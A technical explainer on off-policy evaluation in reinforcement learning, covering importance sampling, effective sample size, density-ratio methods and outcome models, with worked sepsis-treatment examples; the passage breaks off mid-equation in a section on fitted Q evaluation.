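# How far off-policy evaluation can be trusted when a learned policy can only be tested on logged data

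## Estimating a policy's value from records made under another policy

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made another way, often by people. A hospital may have years of records of how its doctors treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and want to know whether a rule that a computer learned from those records, but that has never been used on a patient, would keep more patients alive. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, but statisticians study much the same problem as "dynamic treatment regimes". Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) remark in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* that people in either field are often unaware of the other's work.

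Running the new rule for a while would measure its value directly, and where that is easy, as in a video game, no other method is needed. On patients it may be dangerous. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the best of several untested treatment rules by trial would mean using the bad ones on real people. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an autonomous vehicle's controller has to work from the outset, so a good average over its lifetime is not enough. A streaming service risks less, but Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that long live experiments delay new products and give users poor recommendations in the meantime. In all these settings the evaluator has to rely on logged data, which are records of situations, actions and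 outcomes that somebody collected earlier and that the evaluator cannot add to.

An image classifier is easier to test on stored data than a treatment policy, because the correct label is in the file whatever the classifier answers. A medical record contains the outcome of the treatment the patient got, but not the outcome of any other treatment. Off-policy evaluation must therefore estimate a counterfactual, namely what would have happened if a different policy had chosen the treatments, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) stress in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*.

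### Policies, trajectories and values

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. "Treat every severe case and no mild one" is a policy, and so is even a ward's unwritten habit of treating four severe cases in five. The situation is called the state, and the reward is a number that scores what happened after an action. A trajectory is one complete recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its horizon is the number of decisions in it.

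In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, for example, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The state is a summary of the patient's condition, made every four hours. The action is one of 25 dose combinations, from five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The reward is zero until the last interval, then positive if the patient survives and negative if not. Each patient's stay is one trajectory, with up to 20 decisions.

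In symbols, write $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ for the state, action and reward at decision $t$, and $H$ for the horizon. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Its value is the average total reward it would earn if it were in charge:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H \,\right]$$

The subscript means that $\pi$ picks the actions. Many papers also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The resulting value may not resemble a survival rate. For example, Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100 and discounted by 0.95 per step. With 21% of patients dying and stays averaging 13 steps, the physicians' policy has a value of about 30.

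The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is the one that produced the logged data, here the clinicians. The target policy $\pi_e$ is the one whose value somebody wants to know. (Some papers say "logging policy" for the former and "evaluation policy" for the latter.) Estimating $V(\pi_b)$ takes no special method: average the recorded totals. Estimating $V(\pi_e)$ from the same file is possible at all because the two policies share so much. Under the behaviour policy, a trajectory turns up with probability

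$$p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Switching from the behaviour policy to the target policy replaces $\pi_b$ with $\pi_e$ in the formula and leaves the other factors unchanged, because the same patients arrive and respond to a given drug in the same way. The unchanged factors cancel in the importance weight, which is the probability of a recorded trajectory under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The formula assumes that the state includes everything in the past that is relevant to the future. If it doesn't, $s_t$ must be the whole history.

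### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 500 with mild disease and 500 with severe disease. Clinicians make one decision per patient, whether to treat, so the horizon is 1. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its survival rate. The clinicians treat 20% of the patients with mild disease and 80% of those with severe disease.

| Severity | Clinicians' decision | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
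|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treat | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Mild | Do not treat | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Severe | Treat | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe | Do not treat | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The treatment raises survival by 5 percentage points among mild patients and by 20 among severe patients. But if severity is ignored, the treatment appears to reduce survival, because 335 of the 500 treated patients survived (67%), compared with 400 of the 500 untreated (80%). The overall averages are misleading because four-fifths of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with, compared with one-fifth of the untreated.

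If everyone were treated, 95% of the mild half and 60% of the severe half would survive, so the true value of that policy is 77.5%. If no one were treated, 90% and 40% would survive, for a value of 65%. The clinicians' policy has a value of 73.5%, since 735 of their 1,000 patients lived. Treating only the severe cases would raise survival to 75%. Using the raw averages as policy values would therefore overestimate the value of treating no one by 15 points and underestimate the value of treating everyone by more than 10.

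Real records show the same pattern. Gottesman and colleagues warn that sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that leaves out how sick they were can make a helpful treatment look harmful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a case outside medicine. In Fast Track, a prevention programme for children with behavioural problems, a counsellor's rating of how well a family is functioning determines how many home visits it gets the next semester. Families with many visits were doing worse before the visits began. Comparing them with families who had few, or regressing the children's outcomes on the number of visits, mixes up the effect of the visits with the effect of the problems that prompted them.

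### What has to be true for the records to answer the question

The figure of 77.5% for treating everyone comes from applying the 60% survival rate of the 400 severe patients whom the clinicians treated to the 100 they left untreated. Three assumptions justify this step. To state them, let $R(a)$ be the reward a patient would get under action $a$, whether or not the clinicians chose it, $A$ the action they chose, and $R$ the recorded reward.

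Consistency, written $R = R(A)$, means that the recorded outcome is the one the patient would have had if the target policy had ordered the same action. It holds, for example, when a home page has a single slot and whether a user plays the recommended album depends on that recommendation alone. Douglas and colleagues point out that it can fail in a feed with several slots, or on a social platform where what one user sees affects another. It could also fail in a hospital if "treated" covered very different doses, or if treating all 1,000 patients left nurses too little time per patient for the treatment to work as well as it did for 500.

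No unobserved confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded state, the clinicians' choice was unrelated to how each patient would fare under either action. In the worked example, it is as if the clinicians chose which severe patients to treat by tossing a coin weighted 80 to 20. When each patient faces several decisions, researchers call the condition sequential ignorability, and it must hold at every decision, given everything recorded up to that point.

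Coverage, also called overlap or positivity, means that in every state the target policy would reach, the behaviour policy sometimes took each action the target policy would take. That is, $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0$. The clinicians treated 100 mild patients, so the file contains some evidence about a policy of treating everyone. If they had treated no mild patients, the file would lack the evidence needed to judge that policy. Coverage depends on the target policy, so evaluating a policy of treating no one requires no records of treated patients.

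Together the assumptions turn a statement about what would have happened into one about what is in the file. For a single decision,

$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} \pi_e(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s, a\right]$$

and every term on the right is either known or something one can average from the records. For treating everyone, the sum is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60. Without coverage, one of those averages would have no patients in it. Without the other two assumptions, the averages would exist and would describe the wrong thing.

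An analyst can look for failures of coverage by counting. According to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), these failures appear as treatment rules with almost no exceptions, or as sequences of treatment that hardly any patient followed. But counting is only a partial check. It is easy with two levels of severity, but with dozens of measurements and 20 decisions, nearly every patient's history is unique, and an action missing from the records may be one the clinicians would never take or one they take rarely. The analyst has to decide which histories are similar enough to pool, and the result of the check depends on that decision.

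No statistical test can verify consistency or sequential ignorability, however, as *Deep Bayesian Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Long Follow-up Time* (2021) states. Both concern outcomes that nobody recorded. Without the severity column, the counts in the worked example would fit equally well with a treatment that kills patients and one that saves them. The case for these assumptions therefore has to come from people who know how the decisions were made, and it is often weak. Namkoong and colleagues think sequential ignorability is "almost always violated" when the behaviour policy is unknown, because clinicians act on how patients look and what patients tell them, and little of that reaches the electronic record.

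Off-policy evaluation is much more trustworthy when the evaluator's own organisation designed the behaviour policy. If a firm picks recommendations at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it records about the user, the design rules out unobserved confounding. This holds only if the evaluator's data still include the user information that set those probabilities. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied data sets that their owners simplify before sharing. One public set from Yahoo, for example, describes each user by six numbers derived from 1,193 features. They proved that giving the same description to users whose differences matter to the evaluation can leave a policy's value undetermined, even for someone who knows both policies exactly and has unlimited data.

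### Predicting, ranking and clearing a bar

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on what somebody means to do with it.

A hospital that wants to know how many patients will survive under a new policy needs an estimate close to the policy's true value. *π2vec* (2023), a paper on comparing policies offline, measures how far estimates are from the truth using normalised mean absolute error. An estimate of 67.5% survival for treating everyone is ten points too low, which is too inaccurate for this purpose.

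A developer choosing among candidate policies needs only their order. Tang and Wiens describe the usual routine, which is to split the records in two, learn a set of policies from one part using different settings, score each policy on the other part, and keep the top scorer. An estimator that is always ten points too low still ranks the policies perfectly, giving 67.5% for treating everyone, 65% for treating only the severe cases and 55% for treating no one. The natural measures here are rank correlation and regret. Rank correlation measures the agreement between the estimated and true order, and regret is the value lost by taking the top scorer instead of the best policy. Choosing to treat only the severe cases would give a regret of 2.5 points.

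Lee and colleagues showed that data can determine the difference between two policies' values without determining either value. Something similar can happen when the records lack coverage. If the clinicians had never treated a severe patient, nobody could estimate the value of treating everyone, or of treating only severe patients. But both policies treat every severe patient, so those patients' outcomes cancel in the comparison, and the difference depends only on the mild patients, for whom there are records.

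Ranking policies well does not help much in showing that one of them is no worse than current practice. The clinicians' 73.5% is calculated directly from the logged data, so it has none of the estimator's bias. If the estimates were always ten points too low, treating everyone would score 67.5% and be rejected, although it is the best policy on the list. If they were always ten points too high, treating no one would score 75% and be accepted, and 85 more patients per 1,000 would die. The second mistake is more dangerous, so evaluators usually require a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value will exceed with, say, 95% confidence. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed a way to compute one from logged trajectories. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same three researchers, presented a learning algorithm for which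 the user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable risk. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is no higher than the chosen risk.

Unlike a point estimate, such a bound reflects the amount of data. Treating everyone would save 40 more patients per 1,000 than the clinicians do: 20 of the 400 mild patients they left untreated, and 20 of the 100 severe ones. Comparing treated with untreated patients at each level of severity gives that gain of four percentage points, and a normal approximation puts its 95% lower bound at about 2 points. With 200 patients in the same proportions, the estimated gain is still four points, but the bound drops to about −0.4, and a cautious hospital would stay with its clinicians' decisions. These bounds account only for chance and take the three assumptions as given.

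*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same caution to language-model systems that draft N answers and return the one with the highest score. The behaviour policy is N = 1, and the paper's "Safe Improvement" rule selects a larger N only if the lower bound on the gain over N = 1 is positive. The bounds must hold for all candidate values of N at once, because picking the highest of many estimates tends to favour one that is high by chance.

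## Reweighting recorded trajectories by importance sampling

The clinicians in the worked example treated one mild patient in five. A policy of treating everyone would have treated all five, so each treated mild patient in the file has to stand for five patients and gets a weight of 5. The clinicians treated four severe patients in five, so a treated severe patient gets a weight of 1.25. Untreated patients get a weight of zero, since the policy would leave nobody untreated. Among the treated, 95 mild and 240 severe patients survived, which gives

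$$\frac{95 \times 5 + 240 \times 1.25}{1000} = \frac{775}{1000} = 77.5\%$$

This is the true value of treating everyone. The calculation uses only the recorded outcomes and the clinicians' probability of choosing each action, so it doesn't require a model of how either group responds to the treatment.

The method is importance sampling, an old statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out several versions of it for sequences of decisions. The derivation is short. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, and let $p_e(\tau)$ and $p_b(\tau)$ be its probabilities under the target and behaviour policies. Multiplying and dividing by $p_b$ gives

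$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_\tau p_e(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\, \frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\, G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\, w\, G \,\right], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_e(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi_e(a_H \mid s_H)}{\pi_b(a_H \mid s_H)}$$

The average on the right is over trajectories that the behaviour policy produces, and those are the ones in the file. Coverage is what makes the division by $p_b$ legitimate. With $n$ logged trajectories, the ordinary importance sampling estimator is

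$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

If the behaviour policy is known, this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many files of the same size, however small the files are. It is also consistent, meaning that the estimate from a single file converges on the true value as the file grows. Its weakness is high variance. The weights average 1 in the long run, but a single very large weight can make the estimate absurd. For example, a file with only one patient, a mild case who was treated and lived, gives an estimated survival rate of 500%.

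### The weighted and per-decision forms

A simple repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is weighted, or self-normalised, importance sampling. The estimate from the one-patient file is now 100%, and estimates always stay within the range of the recorded totals. Precup and colleagues explain that an unlikely event still has a huge weight, but that weight also appears in the denominator, which reduces how much the estimate swings.

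Suppose the clinicians' true probability of treating a mild patient is 20% but, by chance, they treated 120 of the 500 instead of 100, and 114 of the 120 (95%) survived. The ordinary estimate rises to 87% because the file has too many patients with a weight of 5. The weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights, 1,100, which gives 79.1%, much closer to the truth.

However, the weighted estimator is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the observed return, which reflects the behaviour policy rather than the policy being evaluated. The bias shrinks as trajectories accumulate, and the estimator is consistent.

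Per-decision importance sampling starts from a different observation, which is that a reward on day one can't depend on a decision on day five. The ordinary estimator nevertheless multiplies the day-one reward by the ratios for all the days. The per-decision form weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{H} w^{(i)}_{1:t}\, r^{(i)}_t, \qquad w_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

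Dropping the later ratios leaves the average unchanged because, in any state $s$, the ratio averages $\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \pi_e(a \mid s) / \pi_b(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s) = 1$, whatever came before. So the per-decision form is also unbiased. It doesn't help with the sepsis records, because the reward there is zero until the last interval, and that final reward is still multiplied by the full product of ratios.

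Using fewer ratios usually reduces variance, but not always. In a two-decision task where the reward is +1 after the first decision and −1 after the second, whatever the actions, every trajectory totals zero, so the ordinary estimator is exactly right each time. The per-decision estimator computes $w_{1:1} - w_{1:2}$, which is zero only on average. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, built two-step examples of this kind. In one of them, the variance was 0.12 for the ordinary estimator and about 0.24 for the per-decision one. The increase comes from the covariance between the terms for different steps. They also proved that the per-decision form is at least as good if the weights correlate positively with the weighted rewards, which they expect when the target policy is close to the best one.

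Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. One behaviour policy chose the two actions with equal probability, and another chose the first action only 20% of the time. Ordinary importance sampling converged slowly and was noisy, and the weighted form did much better. Per-decision weighting was relatively efficient in the long run with the first behaviour policy but slow with the second. Tree backup performed best over medium and long runs. It uses no behaviour probabilities and instead estimates the value of actions not taken, so it relies on an outcome model, as the methods in the next section do.

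They were surprised that a weighted per-decision form did fairly poorly. Their formula probably explains it. It divides by the weights summed over all steps at once, so when the two policies are identical and every weight is 1, it gives the average reward per step instead of the total. Normalising each step separately avoids this:

$$\hat V = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_i w^{(i)}_{1:t}\, r^{(i)}_t}{\sum_i w^{(i)}_{1:t}}$$

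Wang's (2021) lecture slides, *OPE in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce this version from a paper by Jiang and Li, who say it is generally considered the most practical in the family.

### Why long horizons are ruinous

Suppose a target policy is deterministic, meaning it assigns exactly one action to each state, and clinicians choose that action half the time. After one decision, half the trajectories still have a positive weight. After ten decisions, the share is $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024. Out of 10,000 trajectories, about ten then have a weight of 1,024 each, and the rest contribute nothing.

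If the true survival rate under the target policy is 80%, the ordinary estimate from this file has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, partly because the number of matches is random. If 13 trajectories match and ten of those patients live, the ordinary estimate is 102%. The weighted estimate is 10/13, or 77%, with a standard error of about 13 points. Weighting removes the noise from the number of matches, but the estimate is still an average over about ten patients.

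When the surviving weights are unequal, counting them is misleading, and analysts use the effective sample size instead:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten trajectories have equal weights and the rest have none, this gives 10. Five trajectories with weights 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 25/16.5, or about 1.5, because the first has most of the weight. In the worked example, the weights for treating everyone add up to 1,000 and their squares to 100 × 25 + 400 × 1.5625 = 3,125. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/3,125 = 320, although the file has 1,000 patients, 500 of whom were treated.

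In large datasets, the effective sample size is close to the number of trajectories, $n$, divided by the average squared weight. If each decision multiplies that average by the same factor, the average equals the factor raised to the power of the horizon. The table shows the resulting effective sample sizes for 10,000 trajectories.

| Decisions | Deterministic target, clinicians agree 50% of the time | Deterministic target, clinicians agree 90% of the time | Target chooses 80/20, clinicians 50/50 |
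|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 7,353 |
| 5 | 313 | 5,905 | 2,149 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,487 | 462 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,216 | 21 |

An entry of 0.01 means that only about one such file in a hundred would contain any matching trajectory. Collecting more records helps little here, because each further decision doubles the number required. A target policy that stays close to what the clinicians already do helps more, but it has less room to improve on their decisions.

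The last column shows that the problem occurs even when no weight is zero. At each decision the ratio is 1.6 if the recorded action is the one the target favours and 0.4 if it isn't. A typical trajectory has about equal numbers of each, so its weight shrinks by a factor of 0.64 every two decisions, to about 0.01 after 20. The average remains 1 only because a few trajectories have very large weights, up to about 12,000. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved more generally that, under standard conditions on the process, a trajectory's weight goes to zero with probability 1 as the trajectory gets longer, at a rate that depends on how far apart the two policies are. They also proved that the variance of the ordinary estimator grows at least exponentially with the horizon under these conditions. The per-decision estimator has the same problem unless later rewards shrink fast enough.

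This drift towards zero can also make the effective sample size misleadingly high. If the few trajectories with enormous weights are missing from the logged data, the remaining weights may be small and fairly even, and the formula then gives a high effective sample size. An average weight far below 1 is a warning that this has happened.

### When nobody recorded the clinicians' probabilities

Clinicians don't log the probability of each choice they make, so an analyst has to fit a model of the behaviour policy, usually by predicting the recorded action from the recorded state.

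Replacing a known probability with an estimate of it can make the result more accurate. In the file where the clinicians happened to treat 120 mild patients, using the true probability of 20% gave an ordinary estimate of 87%. The observed frequency is 24%, which changes the weight from 5 to 500/120, or about 4.17. The 114 survivors then contribute 114 × 500/120 = 475, as before, and the estimate returns to 77.5%. The estimated probability corrects for the file having, by chance, too many treated patients.

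Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, studied this effect for sequences of decisions. Estimating the behaviour policy from the same trajectories often gave a lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities or estimating them from a separate data set. They proved that, for large samples, the variance is no higher than with the true policy, provided that the family of models includes the true policy. In small samples, the estimator is biased. Letting the fitted policy depend on past states and actions sometimes helped, even when the true policy used only the present state.

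*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) later explained this effect by showing that estimating the probabilities is much the same as adding an outcome model to the estimator, which a doubly robust estimator does explicitly. For ordinary and per-decision importance sampling, using a longer history never raises the large-sample variance and can lower it further. But it adds bias, and the paper's bound on that bias grows exponentially with the horizon. In tests on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using estimated policies generally reduced the error of per-decision importance sampling in large samples but increased its bias. This bias matters for a hospital with a few thousand patients and 20 decisions for each.

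All of this assumes that the model of the clinicians' treatment decisions is essentially right. If the analyst leaves out severity, the fitted probability of treatment in the original file is 50% for everyone, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2. The estimate for treating everyone is then 335 × 2/1,000 = 67%, the misleading raw average that the weights were meant to correct.

Small errors also compound. If the fitted probabilities are 10% too high at each of ten decisions, the weights are 39% of their correct size. Self-normalising cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but a model is more likely to be wrong about some kinds of patient than others.

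The model of the behaviour policy can also be too flexible. Hanna and colleagues warn that overfitting can raise the variance of the estimate, and suggest choosing the model on separate validation data. In the extreme case, a model that fits the logged data perfectly assigns a probability of 1 to every recorded action. Every trajectory that matches a deterministic target policy then gets a weight of 1, so the weighted estimate is the plain average outcome of the patients who got the recommended treatment. That average is not adjusted for how ill the patients were, even though the effective sample size looks good.

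### What it costs to cap the weights

Analysts often clip the weights, replacing any weight above some cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 3 in the worked example, the weight for treated mild patients drops from 5 to 3, while the weight for treated severe patients stays at 1.25. The effective sample size rises from 320 to about 420. But the ordinary estimate falls to 58.5%, because the weights no longer average 1, and the weighted estimate falls to 73.1%.

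The second figure is more likely to mislead because it looks plausible. It is 4.4 points too low, and it puts treating everyone slightly below the clinicians' 73.5%, although that policy is four points better than theirs. Clipping shifted the average towards the sickest patients, whom the clinicians usually treated. In general, clipping reduces the weight of the cases where the target policy differs most from current practice, which are the cases the evaluation is about. More data will not remove the error while the cap stays fixed.

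A gentler alternative is to use importance weights where they are moderate and an outcome model's predictions where they are large. Wang presents one such method, SWITCH, as accepting some bias in exchange for drastically lower variance. The amount of bias depends on how accurate the predictions are where the logged data is sparsest.

### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Trajectory weights discard useful data. If a doctor departs from a deterministic target policy on the first day, the patient's data has a weight of zero from then on. Yet by the third day the patient may be in a state that the target policy would often have produced, and what happens next is evidence about that policy. Density-ratio methods recover this evidence by weighting each state and action by how often it would occur under the target policy relative to the doctors' policy, regardless of which earlier decisions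 led there.

Let $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that a trajectory under policy $\pi$ has state $s$ and action $a$ at step $t$. Then

$$V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{d_t^{\pi_e}(s_t, a_t)}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)}\; r_t \right]$$

The fraction is the average of the trajectory weight $w_{1:t}$ over all the ways of reaching that state and action under the behaviour policy, and this averaging removes the long product.

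*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gain with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the behaviour policy steps clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy steps counterclockwise 80% of the time. A trajectory's weight is the product of a 4 or a 0.25 for each step, and after ten steps its average square exceeds 130,000. But by symmetry each policy spends equal time in every state, so the state ratio is 1 and each step's weight is just its action ratio, 4 or 0.25, however long the trajectory runs.

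Outside such toy cases nobody knows the state ratio, and the file contains no data from the target policy with which to measure it. Liu, Tang and colleagues infer it from a balance condition. For a process that runs indefinitely, the time a policy spends in a state must match the flow into it from other states. Write $w(s)$ for the candidate ratio and $s'$ for the state that follows $s$. If $w$ is right, then for every function $f$,

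$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[ \left( w(s)\, \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - w(s') \right) f(s') \right] = 0$$

and every term in it is computable from recorded steps. The algorithm searches for the $f$ that exposes the largest imbalance, adjusts $w$ to reduce it, and continues until no available $f$ finds much. The function $f$ is often called the critic. If the set of critics includes the target policy's true value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, the largest remaining imbalance bounds the error in the policy's value.

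They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. It generally beat the trajectory-based estimators, and on the taxi it was nearly as accurate as running the target policy. It became more accurate as trajectories got longer, while the trajectory-based estimators became less accurate. But the conditions were favourable. In the taxi test, for example, the behaviour policy was a mixture of the target policy, which came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the version from round 950.

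Several related methods followed. DualDICE, the first of the DICE ("distribution correction estimation") family, learns discounted ratios without needing the behaviour policy's probabilities, which is useful when those are unknown, as with treatment decisions in a hospital. GenDICE and GradientDICE extend it to long-run averages. Marginalised importance sampling, which Wang presents from work by Xie and colleagues, handles a finite horizon by estimating how common each state is at each step under both policies. It suits problems with few enough states to see each one repeatedly, even if there are too many actions to model the transitions fully.

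State-ratio methods all assume that the state is complete. Ordinary and per-decision weights remain valid even if the policies and the patient's prospects depend on the whole history, provided the probabilities condition on it. A state ratio pools patients who reached the same state by different routes, which is a mistake if the route still matters. An analyst can add history to the state, but this leaves less to pool, and with the full history included, the state ratio becomes the trajectory weight again. Zhou and colleagues proved that lengthening the history never reduces the large-sample error of marginalised importance sampling, and in their CartPole tests longer histories consistently gave worse estimates.

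The other drawback is that the ratio must be estimated. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed that if the one-step and state ratios are bounded and known exactly, the variance grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. Estimating the ratio adds error, which may be a bias that averaging does not remove. Even with an exact ratio, state weighting can have a higher variance than ordinary importance sampling. In one of their two-step examples, the variance was 0.32 with state weighting and 0.23 with ordinary importance sampling. Liu, Tang and colleagues note that in the worst case, the error of any estimator must grow exponentially with the horizon. Density-ratio methods work when different trajectories reach the same states.

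The critics must also be rich enough for the balance condition to rule out every wrong ratio. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) introduces FORE, a method that uses no critics. FORE estimates the occupancy ratio, which is the discounted share of time that the target policy would spend on each state-action pair, divided by that pair's share of the records. It starts by weighting every record equally. In each round, it moves the weighted records one step forward, with the target policy choosing the next action, mixes in fresh starting states, and fits a new ratio to the result. With unlimited data and an exact fit, each round multiplies the distance to the true ratio by at most the discount factor $\gamma$.

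In the corresponding method for outcome models, an approximate fit can spoil this progress. The usual safeguard is Bellman completeness, a demanding condition on the model that the next section explains. van der Laan and Kallus proved that FORE does not need this condition, because each fit measures error in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure in which the rounds make progress. The chosen family of models only has to contain the true ratio, or something close to it, not every intermediate ratio. This assumption is weaker, but an analyst still can't confirm from the records that the family is adequate. The state must still be complete, and the records must cover the states and actions with which the target policy starts, as well as those it could reach one step after any record.

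For records that fail this coverage condition, they propose a variant that stops counting rewards when the target policy first reaches a state and action outside the data. If rewards are never negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value, apart from estimation error. The method also estimates how much of the policy's discounted time it left out. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value is a discounted average on the same scale. If the covered part contributes 0.6 and a tenth of the time is missing, the policy's value is between 0.6 and 0.7. This variant caps the ratios to keep them stable, but the cap can introduce a large error. The resulting error in the ratio is at most the average amount by which the true ratio exceeds the cap, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at the sepsis study's discount factor of 0.95.

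## Outcome models and doubly robust estimators

An outcome model predicts what will happen if a patient in a given state gets a given treatment. With an outcome model, an analyst can estimate a policy's value without weights by predicting each patient's outcome under the action the target policy would choose and averaging the predictions. Many papers call this the direct method. In the worked example, the table of survival rates serves as the model, and averaging its predictions gives the 77.5% for treating everyone.

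All 1,000 patients count equally in that average, so the estimate usually varies much less from file to file than one that relies on importance weights. But every error in the model carries over into the estimate. A model that ignores severity predicts 67% for every treated patient, so the estimate is also 67%. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the size of this bias is hard to judge, because there is generally no way to tell from the data how far a family of models is from the truth.

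An outcome model for a single decision is an ordinary regression. If there are several decisions, the model also has to account for how each treatment changes the state at the next decision. Analysts either model these changes explicitly or work backwards from the last decision.

### Learning the dynamics and simulating the policy

A dynamics model gives the probability of each next state, and the average reward, for every state and action. If there are few states, counting is enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, use the observed frequencies

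$$\hat P_t(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n_t(s, a, s')}{n_t(s, a)}$$

where $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ followed state $s$ at step $t$, and $n_t(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that led to $s'$. The analyst then simulates the target policy. The computer draws a starting state, applies the target policy's action, draws the next state from the fitted probabilities, and repeats this until the horizon. The average total reward over many simulated trajectories is the estimate.

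As an example with two decisions, suppose 400 patients arrive with severe disease, and clinicians decide whether to treat them on day one and again on day two. They treat 200 on day one. By day two, 120 of those 200 have only mild disease and 80 still have severe disease. Survival after the second decision follows the rates in the worked example. Under a policy of treating on both days, 60% of simulated patients improve, and 95% of those survive. The other 40% do not improve, and 60% of those survive. The policy's value is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 81%.

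The simulation joins pieces of different patients' stays. The 95% figure can come partly from patients who went untreated on day one, as long as their disease was mild on day two. A simulated trajectory may therefore be one that no real patient followed, and incomplete records are still useful. But like state weighting, simulation goes wrong if how patients reached a state still affects what happens next, for example if patients whose disease became mild only with treatment are frailer than those who improved without it.

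Wang and colleagues also use the fitted model to measure uncertainty. They generate many artificial data sets from it, estimate the policy's value from each, and base a confidence interval on the spread of the estimates. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for a poor choice of states, which distorts the estimates from real and artificial data alike.

Counting no longer works when the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. The analyst must then fit a model that predicts all of tomorrow's measurements, including many that may have little to do with survival.

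### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation estimates the Q function $q_t(s,a)$, the expected total reward from step $t$ onwards if the patient gets action $a$ in state $s$ and the target policy makes every later decision. It does this without predicting the next state.

The analyst starts at the last decision, where there is no future to consider, and regresses the final reward on the state and action. This gives $\hat q_H$. Averaging it over the target policy's choice of action gives the predicted value of being in each state:

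$$\hat v_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\, \hat q_t(s,a)$$

At the decision before, the analyst computes a regression target for each recorded patient,

$$y_t = r_t + \hat v_{t+1}(s_{t+1}),$$

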